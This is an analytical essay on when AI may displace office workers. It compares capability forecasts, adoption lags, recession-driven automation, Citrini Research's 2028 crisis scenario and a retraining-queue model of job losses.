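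The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for AGI: 2050 for the median expert and 2047 for the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group considers 80 percent likely. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, but it can cost up to five times as much as that person. Replacing staff at that price would not save an employer money, but if costs kept falling by 47 percent a quarter, as they recently have, AI would be as cheap as the worker in about eight months.

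The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, and its forecasts may have been too cautious even then. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already estimated that an Anthropic model could do so on tasks that take 3.1 hours.

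The views of the three camps in Tawil's review for Carnegie are harder to compare with these dates. The alarmed camp expects a decade or so and the patient camp expects several decades, but both estimates combine the wait for capable AI with the wait for firms to use it. Tawil finds no shared view on timing in the excited camp.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about the lag?

The next table combines three dates for capable AI with three possible lags. The dates roughly match the forecasts of the *AI 2027* group, Alexander and the expert panel. The lags are Alexander's 25 percent and 50 percent figures and the 20 years he gives for the personal computer.

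| AI can do most office work in | 3-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2031 | 2038 | 2048 |
| 2034 | 2037 | 2044 | 2054 |
| 2050 | 2053 | 2060 | 2070 |

Changing the capability date moves the result by up to 22 years, and changing the lag moves it by up to 17, so the two matter about equally. This comparison is rough because each forecaster defines capable AI differently. The lag may also be shorter if capable AI arrives late, since firms would have had more time to reorganise around weaker models.

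The capability date seems to matter much less among economists. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists what share of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050. Disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy accounted for 39.7 percent of the variance, or spread, in their answers, while disagreement about how able AI would be accounted for only 0.2 percent. The rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues contrast this with the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier conclusion that the dispute was "about the AI, not about the economics".

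The 0.2 percent is small partly because these economists expect very capable AI to have a limited effect. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 is 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow and 55.0 percent if it is rapid. An economist who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance instead of 7 percent would therefore lower the forecast by only about half a percentage point. If economists expected rapid progress to cut participation to 20 percent, the same difference in odds would lower the forecast by about ten times as much. Cunningham could therefore be right about the public argument, in which some people expect such a collapse, while Karger and colleagues are right about economists.

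Their survey also comes close to forecasting the lag. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI can do the work of customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers better than any of them, and as cheaply and reliably. Yet the median economist expects generative AI to assist with only 24 percent of work hours that year, and 62 percent in 2050. The forecast for unemployment in 2030 is 6 percent. These economists evidently expect a lag of decades, although the figures for assisted hours don't show how many people AI would replace.

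### How unused capability builds up

Job losses could still come suddenly after a long delay. Alexander thinks AI will probably surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of AGI, well before his median date for AI doing half of knowledge work. A firm that adopted AI eight years after AGI would then get a far better system than the one it first turned down. The longer firms wait, the more work they could hand over to AI at once.

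AI already has some capabilities that employers are not using. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of realistic professional tasks that take people about seven hours on average. According to Tawil, expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, at least as good as a professional's 83 percent of the time. Employers have not replaced anywhere near that share of their staff. Much of the difference comes from parts of a job that well-defined tasks leave out, so 83 percent greatly overstates what firms could automate tomorrow. But if better models learn to handle those parts, firms will be able to use the capabilities they now leave unused.

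Several things could then make many firms adopt AI at about the same time. A developer might release a model it had been holding back, as in *AI 2027*, or cut its price sharply. Suppose 100 firms each adopt AI once it saves them a certain share of wages. If the savings they require are spread evenly from 1 to 100 percent, a price cut that raises the saving from 50 to 60 percent leads 10 more firms to adopt. If 70 of the firms require a saving of 55 percent, perhaps because they take advice from the same consultants, the same price cut leads at least 70 to adopt.

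A rival's success can have a similar effect. Twenty insurers might each be waiting for another to test whether AI can settle claims without a scandal. Once one has done it for a year and cut its premiums, the others have evidence that it works and a reason to hurry.

Adoption would be more gradual if firms were waiting for different things. A price cut would not help a hospital that needs a change in the law, and a small shop may not have got round to adopting AI. If many firms tried to adopt it at once, they would also drive up the price of scarce computing power, which would delay some of them.

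### Why recessions matter

A recession could lead many firms to reorganise around AI at the same time, because they would lose less business while doing it. Suppose a bank could save $2 million by reorganising its mortgage department around AI, but staff would be unable to serve customers for three months. In a busy year, the lost business would cost $3 million, so the bank waits. In a recession, half as many people apply for mortgages and the lost business costs $1.5 million, so the bank goes ahead even though the AI has not improved.

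Earlier automation seems to have followed this pattern. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites the economists Jaimovich and Siu, who found that routine jobs disappeared mainly in recessions and did not come back. Goldman Sachs similarly reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

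The steps are better evidence of when employers cut routine jobs than of why, and alone they don't prove that automation caused the losses. Some of these workers made goods that the US later imported, and Levy Yeyati cites research finding that competition from China reduced local employment for more than a decade. A recession can also close a factory that was already failing for reasons other than automation.

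Goldman Sachs expects AI to follow the same pattern. In October 2026 its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that up to 9 percent of American workers could lose their jobs during the transition to AI. In its November outlook, the bank said the layoffs many people had feared in 2026 had not happened. It expects low hiring and few layoffs to continue for another year before AI has a larger effect.

Losing 9 percent of jobs would be more disruptive the faster it happened. US employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month, or 1 percent of the workforce, so 9 percent is about 14.4 million people. Spread over ten years, these losses would add 120,000 layoffs a month, an increase of 7.5 percent that would be hard to notice. Over two years, they would add 600,000 a month, an increase of more than a third.

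Goldman's timing doesn't follow directly from its theory. If AI job losses become obvious only in a recession, they should appear in the next one, but the bank forecasts 2.4 percent growth and no recession in 2027. Record-low claims for unemployment benefits also fit the view that AI isn't about to displace many people. But Goldman has given a rough date, so its forecast can be tested from 2028.

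Lichtenberg contrasts the bank's forecast with two sceptical views. Narayanan argues that as AI takes over a job's central tasks, people spend more time checking and supervising, like a sandwich whose bun grows as its filling shrinks. If so, there may be less unused capability than test scores suggest. The political writer Richard Hanania lists reasons a manager might keep staff whom AI could replace, such as wanting people to boss around, needing someone to share the blame, or not wanting to feel guilty about cutting jobs.

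Hanania's reasons explain a delay well, but jobs that last only for those reasons are not very secure. A company can afford staff it doesn't strictly need while profits are high, but its owners are most likely to stop paying for them when sales fall. Workers would be safer if Narayanan is right, because a firm still needs people to check its work in a recession.

### The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis

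The recession discussed so far had other causes, and AI made it worse. In February 2026, the macroeconomic research firm Citrini Research (Fortune, 2026) imagined AI causing the recession itself. Its essay, *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), is written as a memo from June 2028. By then, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the stock market has fallen by 38 percent, according to The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026). Citrini calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", as quoted in OODA Loop's brief, also titled *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*.

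The crisis comes from a loop:

1. AI improves, and companies lay off white-collar workers.
2. Those workers spend less.
3. Falling sales squeeze profits, so companies invest more in AI to cut costs.
4. AI improves again, and companies lay off more people.

Citrini's memo describes this loop as having "no natural brake". The loop spreads to banks because white-collar incomes support much of the $13 trillion mortgage market.

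Citadel Securities replied that AI which can improve itself does not necessarily spread through businesses as fast as it improves. This is a strong objection to the date, because if Goldman is right that layoffs will stay low through 2027, nearly all of the rise in unemployment would have to happen in the first half of 2028. It is a weaker objection to the loop. New technologies typically spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, so a slow start is little evidence of how fast adoption will later become.

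Citadel also argued that higher productivity increases the supply of goods and services, which is normally good for the economy. When a company replaces a $100 wage with $20 of AI, the $80 it saves becomes either lower prices, which leave customers with money for other things, or profit, which shareholders can spend or invest. The $20 pays for chips, electricity and the people who build data centres. Citrini joked in its memo that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, but the machines' owners and suppliers do spend money.

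The memo's "Ghost GDP", in which output grows while the consumer economy shrinks, is possible only if somebody buys the extra output. Investors building data centres could buy it for a while, but they would eventually need paying customers.

Citadel supported its view that people will always want more by citing John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would eventually work 15 hours a week. Keynes underestimated how much people would want to buy. Etzioni answers that wanting more helps only if people have the income to pay for it. If most of the gains go to a few very rich people, their extra spending won't replace the spending of millions of office workers. The loop is therefore stronger when companies keep the savings as profit than when competition forces them to cut prices.

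Evidence is mixed on whether companies automate more when sales fall. The history of routine jobs suggests that companies cut such jobs in recessions, and an AI subscription requires less money upfront than a new machine. But companies short of cash also cancel projects, including the reorganisation that makes AI useful.

The last step, from more spending on AI to better AI, is doubtful in a crisis. Developers need investors' money to buy chips, and a 38 percent fall in the stock market would make that money much harder to raise. Even if AI stopped improving, it could still take more jobs until firms were using all of its existing capabilities, and then the loop would stop.

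A loop can also make a downturn worse even if it eventually fades out. Suppose companies cut $100 of wages, and total spending falls by $60 after counting unemployment benefits, savings and the extra spending of people who gain. If 60 percent of the lost sales would have paid wages, workers lose another $36 in wages. That leads to a further loss of about $13, and so on. Total wage losses come to $100 / (1 − 0.36), or about $156. The table shows what happens if falling sales also lead companies to automate more.

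| Further wages lost for each $100 lost | Total wages lost after an initial $100 |
|---|---|
| $36 (lower spending only) | $156 |
| $66 (another $30 from extra automation) | $294 |
| $90 | $1,000 |
| $100 or more | No limit |

"No natural brake" describes only the last row. To get there from the first row, automation would have to cut another $64 in wages for every $100 already lost, in every round. Governments and central banks would also respond with larger benefits or lower interest rates. The other rows are more plausible but could still turn a manageable number of layoffs into a serious recession.

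Etzioni similarly thinks that the loop is overstated and will take longer to arrive than many people expect, but that major upheaval is coming.

### The retraining queue

Even if spending holds up, the same number of job losses can do more harm when they come faster. Levy Yeyati models this as a queue, in which displaced workers wait until they either retrain for other work or give up and leave the labour force for good. AI eventually displaces a fixed share of workers, and adoption follows an S-shaped curve whose speed can vary.

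The share of workers losing their jobs each year peaks at ī × κ / 4, where ī is the share AI eventually displaces and κ is the rate at which adoption spreads. If AI eventually displaces a fifth of all workers and adoption takes 22 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, the peak is 1 percent of workers a year. If adoption takes five and a half years, the peak is 4 percent. The total number displaced is the same, but with faster adoption many more of them are looking for new jobs at the same time.

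For example, suppose AI displaces one million workers who all need retraining, and a country can retrain 100,000 a year. At the end of each year, a tenth of those still waiting give up. The last column shows the results if the country can retrain 200,000 a year instead.

| The million lose their jobs over | Longest queue at the end of a year | People who give up | People who give up if capacity doubles |
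|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 369,000 | 175,000 | 0 |
| 2 years | 684,000 | 265,000 | 126,000 |

Workers all retrain immediately if AI takes their jobs over ten years, but more than a quarter never work again if it takes the same jobs over two.

Levy Yeyati's model is less rigid than this example, because the number of people who retrain each year grows with the queue. If workers in the queue gave up at a constant rate, the same share would give up at any speed of adoption. Faster adoption does permanent damage in the model because Levy Yeyati assumes that people give up more readily when the queue is crowded and the jobs at the end of it pay less. This assumption is plausible, and the long-lasting losses in places exposed to Chinese imports support it, but the size of the effect for AI is unknown. AI might also shorten the queue by teaching people new skills, or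 lengthen it by taking over the jobs they are training for.

In the basic version of the model, faster adoption can eventually raise the wages of workers who stay, because so many others have left. A harmful transition could therefore look successful if judged by wages alone. Levy Yeyati also concludes that firms adopt AI too quickly, because none of them bears the effects of the congestion it causes. Better retraining raises the best speed of adoption, so a country that retrains workers well has less reason to slow adoption.

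In the queue, the outcome for workers depends on how long the job losses are spread out, not on how long they take to begin. If firms wait ten years and then all adopt AI within two, the last row of the table applies. The wait helps only if people use it to adjust. With careers of 40 years, about a quarter of an occupation's workers would retire during a ten-year wait, so the occupation could shrink by that much without layoffs if young people stopped entering it. But they would have to see the change coming while the occupation was still hiring.

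Governments could also use the delay to expand retraining. Karger and colleagues cite research on a US programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The programme shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average and raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000. But some of the economists they surveyed doubted that such programmes could keep up if AI advanced rapidly.
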